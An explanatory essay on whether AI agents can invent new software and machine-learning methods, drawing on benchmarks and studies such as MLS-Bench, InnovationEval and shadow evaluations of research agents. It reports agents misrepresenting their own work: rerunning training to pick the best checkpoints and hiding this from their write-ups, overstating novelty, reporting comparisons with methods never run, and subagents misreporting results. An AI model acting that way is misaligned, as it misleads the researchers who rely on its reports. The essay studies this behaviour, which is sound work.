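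AI systems can make software much faster without producing a new algorithm. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to make a central step in computing on encrypted data 2.5 times as fast. The biggest gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which nearly halved the running time. The researchers had written their prompts to steer the search away from new algorithms, so the lack of any is no evidence about whether the model could have produced one.

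### Whole programs

In all these projects, people had already decided what the program's parts were and which ones the model could change. Cheng and colleagues found that their searches worked best on small, self-contained parts such as a scheduler, and had trouble with changes that required coordinated edits to several modules. An agent that writes a whole program has to choose the parts itself.

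The best-known example is a C compiler that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write in parallel in early 2026. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. Anthropic called it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Critics objected that Claude had been trained on the source code of existing open-source compilers. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, compared the program to a competent textbook implementation and saw nothing novel in its design.

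The agents kept a large program coherent, which takes more than reproducing pieces of other compilers. But they had good reason to use the standard compiler design, in which one part reads the source code, another improves an intermediate version and a third produces machine code. Carlini had asked for a compiler that worked, not a new kind of compiler. The task was also unusually easy to check, because the agents could compare their results with those of GCC, an established compiler. Programs built with their compiler ran more slowly than those built with GCC, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

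Epoch AI's MirrorCode lets the model decide more of the program's structure. The model can run an existing program but can't see its source code, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. In ProgramBench, a similar benchmark, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation but no internet access, and it also chooses the programming language. SuanNi reports in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* that GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass a ProgramBench task perfectly.

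These tests could reveal a lot about architecture because they specify a program's behaviour and leave its design open. But the scores depend only on behaviour, so programs with matching outputs get the same marks whether they are well organised or tangled, and whether their architecture is new or copied from the original.

### Do agents fall back on the same designs?

There is little evidence on how AI systems design large software, because hardly anyone has had agents build the same large system many times and compared the architectures. The existing evidence comes mostly from smaller programs and suggests that models tend to repeat certain design choices but can make different ones.

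The first models tested on ProgramBench tended to put everything in a single large file, unlike the people who wrote the original programs. In the Berkeley experiments, GPT-5 wrote longer programs than Gemini 3, averaging 461 lines compared with 289, and divided them into more helper functions. Average length varied about as much with the search system, from 262 to 458 lines.

The starting program also strongly influences what a search finds. On the SQL problem, searches that began with several copies of the best published algorithm never scored above 0.74. Only searches that the researchers started from programs with different structures scored higher, and one of these reached 0.7755. The models were good at developing a structure but didn't produce enough variety on their own. However, the same starting program can lead to different designs. When Gupta and colleagues ran two searches from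 the same Mockingjay code, one kept the code's core and the other replaced it.

Even a good experiment on large systems would be hard to evaluate, because the benefits of an architecture often appear only when the software has to change. Comparing two architectures fairly means building the system twice and then making the same changes to both, which few companies would pay human programmers to do.

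Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* comes closest to testing whether AI systems produce new software designs. It follows an agent's code through 196 checkpoints in 36 problems and measures how bloated and repetitive the code becomes. GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of the checkpoints when only the core requirements counted, but 16% by the strictest standard. Bloat is a symptom of poor design, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a design is new. A tidy program with a conventional architecture would score as well as one with a new architecture.

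Cheap agents could make a fair comparison of software architectures affordable. One group of agents could build the same system with several architectures, and another could make a long series of changes to each version. Researchers could then score each architecture by the cost of its changes. The result would still depend on which changes the researchers thought of, and an architecture that suits agents may not suit people.

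## Can agents invent machine-learning methods as good as human ones?

Machine-learning methods are software designs too, and AI systems would have to invent new ones to take over AI research. An optimizer, for example, is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. Researchers can compare two optimizers by training a model with each, but one training run can beat another for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a larger network, better settings or luck. A fair test has to rule these out.

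### How MLS-Bench isolates the method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, from robotics to forecasting. In each task, the agent gets working code and has to improve one component, such as the optimizer for pretraining a small language model. The agent sees the full code of the human baselines, usually at least three, including the strongest method the researchers could reproduce. Its method then has to work in several settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

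To limit gains from tuning, the benchmark locks the settings that all methods share, such as the batch size, and lets the agent edit only the component under study. The editable region is just large enough to fit every established method for the problem. The researchers checked this by rewriting each baseline inside the region and requiring it to match its published performance.

The control on tuning is weaker for constants that belong to the method itself, which agents can still edit. Under the prompt's rules, tuning doesn't count as a contribution, but the evaluator can't enforce this. In one robotics task, the agent is allowed to change little more than the choice of a standard sampler and its number of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried several combinations and submitted one of them, and experts who read the submission called this the expected outcome.

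Larger networks often score better, so the evaluator rejects any submission whose trainable parameters exceed a cap. When Lyu and colleagues removed the cap on four tasks, some oversized submissions beat the best human method.

A win on MLS-Bench does not prove that an agent invented a method, because it is hard to stop a model from recalling an existing one. Agents have no web search, and the strongest reproducible method is already a baseline, so an agent gains nothing by remembering it. But a model could still remember a better method that the researchers had not reproduced.

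Full-scale tests would cost too much, so Lyu and colleagues shrink the tasks. Because some methods help small models but not large ones, they shrink a task only if the baselines keep their published ranking at the smaller size.

### What the scores mean

On each measurement, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. If a perfect result exists, such as 100% accuracy, the formula for a result *x* is

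score = 100 × ((*x* − worst) / (perfect − worst))^γ

where γ is whatever makes the best baseline's score come out at 50. If the worst baseline is 70% accurate and the best 90%, γ is about 1.7, and a new method with 92% accuracy scores 59. Measurements without an upper limit use a curve that flattens towards 100. On that curve, a method that doubles the best baseline's lead over the worst scores 80.

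The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 60, 60 and 20 give 41.6, whereas their ordinary average is 46.7. The best human method on a task can still score below 50, because another baseline may beat it in one of the settings.

### Human methods 42.6, best agent 36.0

Lyu and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each agent could take 20 actions, including three test runs. The best human methods averaged 42.6 across the 12 areas. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, and the other three models between 23.2 and 27.8. Revision helped a good deal, since Opus 4.6 had averaged 28.1 on its first test runs.

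In four areas, at least one agent had a higher average than the human methods. The table shows these four and two of the areas where agents did much worse:

| Area | Tasks | Best human methods | Highest agent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 13 | 41.3 | 50.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Robotics | 12 | 41.7 | 45.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Deep learning | 11 | 41.3 | 44.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
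| Language models | 18 | 43.7 | 43.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Vision and generation | 11 | 41.3 | 34.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| AI for science | 10 | 43.3 | 34.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The optimization result is the most convincing because three of the five agents beat the human average there. The lead in language models is only 0.1 points, too small to be meaningful. Even picking the best agent in each area after the fact gives an average of only 39.5, still below that of the human methods.

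An agent had the baselines' code and results, so it could have scored 42.6 by submitting the best one unchanged, but the prompt ruled out copying. The best agent therefore lost 6.6 points by trying something new. Most new ideas in machine learning don't beat the best existing method either. The human score comes from the best of many published methods, while the agent had three test runs.

### What the experts saw in the code

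Experts on the research team read a selection of the submissions. They found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had been shown and presented the result as new. New mechanisms were rare, and agents usually didn't explain why the mechanisms should help. GPT-5.4 had the most structurally different ideas but tended to overstate their novelty. Claude Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning and wrote the cleanest code. The two weakest models often presented a search for better settings as a new method.

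In one task, the program planned a robot's movements by starting with random movements and gradually removing the noise. One baseline steered it towards good plans with a separate network that evaluates them, and another trained the planner itself to aim for a requested reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro combined the two methods and then used the separate network to rank 64 candidate plans. This was the best agent result on the task, but the experts called it a recombination. GPT-5.4 also combined the two methods, added several more components and named the result HEDGE, which did worse than the baseline it was built on.

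In another task, agents redesigned the way a robot-control model rescales its internal numbers. One agent tried two ideas that the experts considered reasonably novel, but neither consistently beat the baselines. Qwen 3.6 Plus blended two existing ways of rescaling and had the clearest improvement of the five agents. This suggests that combining existing methods can be a better way to get a high score than trying new ones.

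The experts did not judge the human baselines in the same way, and some of those would also turn out to combine known techniques. Nothing suggests that the experts read the submissions without knowing their source. Without a blind comparison of human and model methods, their judgments do not settle whether models recombine known ideas more than people do.

### A test of code similarity

Lyu and colleagues also looked for borrowing with a statistic. For each submission, they measured how much of its code overlapped with each baseline, by dividing the number of short code sequences the two had in common by the number in either. They then averaged the baselines' scores, giving more weight to the ones that the submission resembled:

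*q* = Σ *sᵢβᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the similarity to baseline *i* and *βᵢ* is its score. If a submission has a similarity of 0.6 to a baseline that scored 50, 0.2 to one that scored 20 and 0.2 to one that scored 0, then *q* is 34. If agents get their results mainly by imitation, a submission's own score should rise with *q*.

The trend held across the five models combined, but among individual models it was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the three with the lowest scores. Lyu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to imitate strong baselines than to explore.

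The test is rough. Someone who makes a real improvement to a strong method also ends up with code that resembles the original. SIEVE, for example, would look nearly identical to FIFO-Reinsertion by this measure. A submission that borrows an idea but rewrites the code would look original.

### More tests and more freedom

Three test runs are very few, so Lyu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro larger budgets on six tasks that were quick to run. Sixteen separate attempts, or one long attempt with up to 16 tests, often raised the best score on the easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, the score stayed below the best human method. The apple-picking model predicts this early levelling-off.

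An evolutionary search with OpenEvolve had a different problem. It was given results from two of the three settings, and its scores on those two held steady or rose while performance in the hidden setting fell. Training a smaller model during the task, as TTT-Discover does, had the same result.

Agents also generally did worse when they had to plan their own experiments. On five pretraining tasks, the researchers replaced two of the three full-size training runs with an equal amount of computing that the agent could divide up itself. It could try ideas on a model with 51 million parameters before moving to one with 345 million. A good researcher would welcome this, because many small runs use only as much computing as one full-size run. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of this computing, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and scored lower.

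A lack of knowledge did not seem to be the agents' main problem. Web search, textbook theory and detailed derivations from the baseline papers each helped only modestly, and ordinary revision helped just as much. When Lyu and colleagues told agents to optimize an existing method instead of inventing one, the weaker models did better, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way.

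### Newer models on the shorter version

Developers now report scores on MLS-Bench-Lite, a set of 30 of the harder tasks from all 12 areas. The Chinese developer Kimi (2026) published these in July:

| Model | Score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.9 | Claude Code |
| Kimi K3 | 48.3 | KimiCode |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.8 | Claude Code |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.4 | Claude Code |
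| GPT-5.5 | 35.5 | Codex |

Some of these comparisons are unreliable because the models used different scaffolds, but the gains within one scaffold are large. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 11 points more than GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5 scored seven more than Opus 4.8. The human average of 42.6 covers the full set of 140 tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on these 30. But the best human methods averaged less than 48 in every area of the full benchmark, so Fable 5 may have matched or beaten them on these 30 tasks.

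新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, points out that an agent can beat a baseline's total score through better tuning, more search or a new arrangement of old parts. A higher score therefore would not show that Fable 5 invents methods. Experts have read only the older models' code, so someone would have to read the new models' code to check whether they do.

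The tasks are also becoming training material. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), which trains models to judge research ideas before anyone tests them, used some MLS-Bench-Lite tasks to collect its training data and then tested on the whole set. The paper discloses this overlap, but other developers may not disclose theirs.

### A human method hidden from the agents

Another way to test for invention is to see whether an agent can do as well as a method people have already found, without having read about it. ResearchGym, from early 2026, removed the proposed methods from the code behind published papers. An agent running GPT-5 improved on the remaining baselines in 1 of 15 runs.

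Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a newer and more expensive test of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round. The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way to train language models by reinforcement learning. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

SDPO addresses a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning. When a program fails its tests, the usual training signal is one number for the whole attempt. That number doesn't identify which of several hundred tokens was the mistake, and if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing. Running the program often produces an error message that explains what went wrong, but the usual signal leaves it out.

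SDPO uses that message as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem, and the evaluator returns feedback in words, such as a runtime error.
2. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, goes through the failed attempt again and assigns a new probability to each token. It doesn't write a new answer.
3. Training pushes the model without the feedback towards the probabilities it gave with the feedback.

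*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* calls the better-informed copy the self-teacher. In simplified form, the push on each token is

log(probability with feedback) − log(probability without feedback)

Suppose the model wrote a loop that runs one step too far and gave the faulty token a probability of 0.6. After the model reads the error message "index out of range", it gives the same token a probability of 0.1. The push is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes that token much less likely. If the error message doesn't affect a token's probability, the push on that token is zero. The model can therefore learn something specific from one failed attempt, without a stronger model to teach it.

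The parts of SDPO already existed. Distillation, which trains one model to match another's predictions, is an old technique, and people routinely paste error messages into prompts. Boden would probably call SDPO a combination, a kind of creativity that even sceptics tend to agree language models have.

### From 35% to 15%

Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Each agent had to develop a new training technique that beat a strong baseline, handling everything from the first idea to the final analysis. Owen and Bye scored each technique by how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline it achieved.

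On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. They also excluded gains from outside the rules of the task. Together, these adjustments reduced the figure to 15%. For example, if SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's technique would raise it from 50 to 51.5. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

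Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. Training involves chance, so the best of several runs scores higher than a typical run even if the method does nothing. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The agents' notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

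The write-ups also described the techniques at length, even though they had very little effect, and barely credited earlier work. MLS-Bench's experts had similarly complained that agents presented recombinations as new. Counting AI inventions from the agents' own reports will therefore overestimate the number.

### Was it the ideas or the execution?

While Owen and Bye were finishing their work, newer models appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they no longer had to invent the method. If the earlier models had lacked only the idea, the newer ones should have matched SDPO.

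No agent invented a machine-learning method as good as the human ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model, with a technique based on a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still did not reach the published result.

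So execution was an obstacle, which is consistent with what happened on MLS-Bench when agents planned their own experiments. But Sol and Fable 5 didn't submit anything comparable to SDPO, and they may have lacked the idea as well as the skill to make it work.

The two are hard to separate. Fable 5.1 had the right idea but dropped it because its first experiments failed. If Sol had thought of something like SDPO by itself, it could easily have done the same, and its final submission would look like the work of an agent with no good ideas. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to properly test the ideas that agents abandon.

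A human baseline would also help, because papers are often difficult to reproduce and a skilled engineer with the same text and computing budget might fall short too.

### What one hidden method can prove

A success on InnovationEval would have been strong evidence that an agent can invent methods, provided it had not read about the method. The failures are weaker evidence that agents cannot. An agent that could match one published method in five would be an extraordinary researcher, but it would still fail on a single target 80% of the time. The chance of it failing on all of ten different targets would be only 11%, so that result would be much stronger evidence. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other methods.

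The test also compares an agent's one project with the best of many human projects, picked out after the results were known. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many other teams tried to improve on the same baseline and failed.

Hiding a method from agents also stops working once new models have learned it. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and the newest models had learned it by October. Shadow evaluations avoid this problem by having agents work on the questions of research projects that haven't been published yet.

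### Twenty useful edits out of 700

Agents seem to do much better when each test is quick and any improvement counts. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent edits a language model's training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. Karpathy left an agent running for about two days. It tried around 700 edits and found about 20 that helped. Applied together to a larger model, those edits cut its training time by about 11%.

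Several of these edits corrected Karpathy's oversights, such as a missing scaling factor and poorly chosen optimizer settings. They were useful, but closer to tuning than to inventing a new method.

About one in 35 autoresearch tests produced an improvement. At that rate, an agent with only three test runs, as on MLS-Bench, would have about an 8% chance of finding one. Much of the difference between autoresearch and MLS-Bench may therefore come from how many tests the agent can run. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because larger budgets on MLS-Bench soon stopped helping.

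*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes an independent project that also used SDPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model to make better edits in autoresearch.

### Muon and the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison, because people and agents can work on the same problem. The best-known method to come out of the contest is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced in 2024.

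Most optimizers, including Adam, treat each weight separately. Muon treats all the weights that connect two layers as one matrix. Averaging recent training steps gives a matrix *M* of proposed changes, which one can write as

*M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ says how large the change is in each. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon discards Σ and applies *UV*ᵀ instead, so the model changes by the same amount in every direction. If the sizes were 10 and 0.1, both become 1, and a rare but useful pattern is no longer drowned out.

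Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be too slow. Muon gets close to *UV*ᵀ by repeating a short formula about five times:

*X* ← *aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

It starts from a scaled-down copy of *M*, and the constants *a*, *b* and *c* push every size towards 1. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

Muon also recombines earlier ideas. Its repeated formula belongs to a family of methods from the 1930s, and an older optimizer called Shampoo, without its running averages, changes the weights in nearly the same way. Experts who read Muon as critically as they read the agents' submissions could have listed its known parts, but they would also have found a clear reason why it should work, which most of the agents' new mechanisms lacked.

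新智元 argues that methods such as Adam matter because they keep working with other data, other models and larger scales. Muon, one of the baselines in MLS-Bench's optimizer task, also meets this standard. Kimi trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 with a variant of Muon that separately handles each attention head (one of the parallel units inside a layer).

People have set nearly all the speedrun records, and AI contributions have been smaller so far. In nine days on Prime Intellect's version of the contest, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between its first score and the human record, far more than the 15% of SDPO's gain that Sol achieved. But Fable 5 could build on public techniques from years of human work, and the score doesn't show how much of its progress came from new methods.

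According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. The company does not claim that the early version also designed K3's new architecture or its variant of Muon.

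## Can agents carry out a research project that has no score to raise?

On MLS-Bench and in the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent can test a change and see whether a number goes up or down. Many research projects have no such number. To find out whether a certain kind of detector is possible, a researcher has to choose which ideas to try, decide what evidence would answer the question, and notice when an approach has failed. An agent could run every experiment correctly and still have nothing worth publishing. If AI systems invent only where results are easy to score, they should do much worse on projects like this.

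### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two shadow evaluations. In a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. That paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

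- **Personas**, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The question was whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its weights, so that people could measure, combine and control them.
- **TabPFN**, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions about new rows of a table from labelled examples, without retraining. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this, ignores harmless changes in the data, and exploits something particular to models of this kind.

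Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with internet access, GPU credits and $3,000 for model use. They could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. People patched one bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite at the end. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

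The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave the Personas paper a 2 and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1. The Personas paper got its highest mark for originality, 3 out of 4, but its evidence was weaker. The agent picked five traits by hand, trained the model on text full of words typical of those traits, and then measured the traits mainly by counting such words. A high score could therefore mean that the model had learned little more than vocabulary.

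### What went wrong

Both authors found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones first. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The Personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It saw some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped after five hours.

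When the TabPFN agent ran out of approaches, it concluded that signals from inside the model offer no advantage and wrote a paper about that instead of starting again. It was probably right to drop the signals it had tried, since in Nguyen's own experience they don't work. But it wrongly inferred from a few failures that nothing else could succeed, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain.

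In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it called the hand-picked traits "the friendliest possible case". The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". One difficulty was that the AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

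The agents also stopped with most of their budgets for model use unspent. The Personas agent had used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer rejected it again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work more slowly.

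Over several days, the agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. One agent never used its credit for the best outside reviewing tool.

But unlike the agents on InnovationEval, which had inflated their results, these two were honest and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The Personas agent gave a rival method the same training budget and found that its own main claim no longer held. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

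### How much two cases can show

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the research questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser, a co-author of the original TabPFN paper, was on the core team that ran the study. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team discloses this and says in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in future. Bias seems unlikely to explain the verdicts, because the agents' own reviewer also kept rejecting the papers.

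A weak scaffold was another possible explanation, so the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used data that had shifted in the real world, a clear improvement. But its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

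A better scaffold could still help. The team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after some pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had. Extra reasoning was more useful. Without it, the pilot agents had written papers too poor to send to the original authors.

### Too few ideas, or too sure too soon?

The study's co-authors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others blame epistemic lock-in, meaning that they settled on early conclusions and could not use later evidence.

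If the agents lack creativity, fresh copies of the same model should have similar first ideas and get stuck around the same point. A person could then rescue the project by suggesting a new approach halfway through. If the problem is lock-in instead, a fresh copy that hasn't seen the failures or an agent whose scaffold forces it to start again should do better. A person's suggestion would help less, because the agent might drop it after one weak test.

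The good early ideas fit lock-in better than a lack of creativity. The Codex run fits a lack of creativity better, because that agent spent most of its time on different hypotheses and still found nothing new. Some co-authors instead see failures of reasoning and logic, and the TabPFN agent seems to have made one when it drew a general conclusion from a few failed signals. A direct test would be to give the problem to subagents with no memory of the failed approaches, which would be fairly easy to run. The OpenClaw agents could start such subagents but rarely did so for this purpose, and each had enough of its model budget left to repeat everything it had done.

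*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system designed to decide from the evidence whether to continue, revise or stop an experiment. In one comparison it had five recorded problems, while other research systems had between 11 and 27. This suggests that a scaffold can prevent some errors. However, the project was to raise a retrieval score, which went from 32.84 to 34.69, so the agent could use the score to judge whether an idea was working.

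A larger study, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), compared 456 agent runs with 152 papers that earned talks at ICLR, another leading conference. The agents often failed to reach the human authors' key decisions. This is weaker evidence than rejection by experts, because a different decision can be just as good.

### Papers that look better than their experiments

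*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more projects in less depth. Three agents chose their own questions and wrote 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science. An AI tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers checked them by hand.

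| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript, out of 10 | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match its results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

A tool that judged only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as human ones. But the tool can barely tell good papers from bad ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to papers that ICLR had rejected, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers had put the same two groups 1.52 points apart.

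The drop in the second row may partly reflect stricter reviewers, since different AI systems gave the two sets of scores. The faults that the researchers confirmed by hand are firmer evidence, because checking whether a number in a paper matches the output file doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported comparisons with methods that it had never run, which nobody could have discovered from the text. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. More computing power didn't help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated the GPU projects on eight much faster chips.

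The hand check deliberately covered only integrity, so it provides little evidence about whether the ideas were new. The models are also from early 2026, and newer systems seem to have fixed the most blatant faults. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems and wrote a paper about each success. In an audit, the team could reproduce the reported scores and found that all 1,814 references were real. This is a much better record than the one from ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues' test. But each problem came with a human result to beat, so the system did not have to work out what would count as an answer.

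### AI-written papers in peer review

Developers have also submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, Sakana AI sent three papers by its AI Scientist system to an ICLR workshop, a smaller event attached to the main conference. Reviewers gave one an average rating of 6.33, just above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as planned, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At that rate, about two of three typical workshop submissions would be accepted, so one in three is not impressive.

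Zochi, a system from the company Intology, went further the same year with a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The paper uses tree search to find conversations that get a language model to break its safety rules. Tree search is an old method, so this looks like a new use of it.

Acceptance depends a good deal on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, each rejects around half of the papers the other accepts. Reviewers are also short of time. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to one large AI conference doubled in a year to nearly 29,000, and that early-career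 researchers do much of the reviewing, usually unpaid.

A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, ten would cost about $90 and have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

Even a careful and consistent review wouldn't settle whether a paper's idea is new. Zhang and colleagues point out that leading machine-learning conferences tell reviewers not to reject a paper only for lack of novelty. This rule is sensible because a careful test of an old idea can be valuable, but it also allows a paper with no new method to pass.

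### Could an AI reviewer supply the missing score?

If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a score, and a project like the TabPFN one would become more like cache eviction. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than expert human reviews on every measure they could construct. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) have already trained an agent using a reward from an AI judge, which grades how well the agent replicates published papers. Replication requires some exploration because papers leave out details, but the judge can compare the result with a finished paper, which it couldn't do for a new project.

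Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers did reject two bad papers, but the experiment included no good ones, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. Training against an unreliable reviewer could also make agents better at getting its approval, and the Stanford tool already rewarded polished writing and plausible ideas that didn't work. If agents start to produce some papers that the original authors would accept, shadow evaluations could help test a reviewer before anyone trains agents against it.

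## What the evidence implies for when AI research will be automated

Few forecasts of automated AI research give a date for when AI systems will invent well. Invention affects these forecasts indirectly, through guesses about how much of AI research depends on new designs and how much progress the rest of the work can produce without them. Forecasters can expect a big acceleration from agents that never have an original idea if they think new designs take up a tenth of researchers' time, but not if they think it is half.

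### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster, and the same formula works for a research project. If *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and agents work 100 times as fast as people on the parts they can do. If agents can do 90 days' worth of the work, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. With the remaining ten days, the project takes 10.9 days, so research goes about nine times as fast. If agents can do only 50 days' worth, the project takes 50.5 days, which is about twice as fast. Faster agents would hardly help, because even infinitely fast ones would make research only ten times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

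In the 90% case, people's ten days make up 92% of the remaining time. If people spend those days having ideas and judging results, a little help with that work would save more time than any further gain in coding speed. Agents that halved the ten days would raise the overall speed-up from nine times to 17 times.

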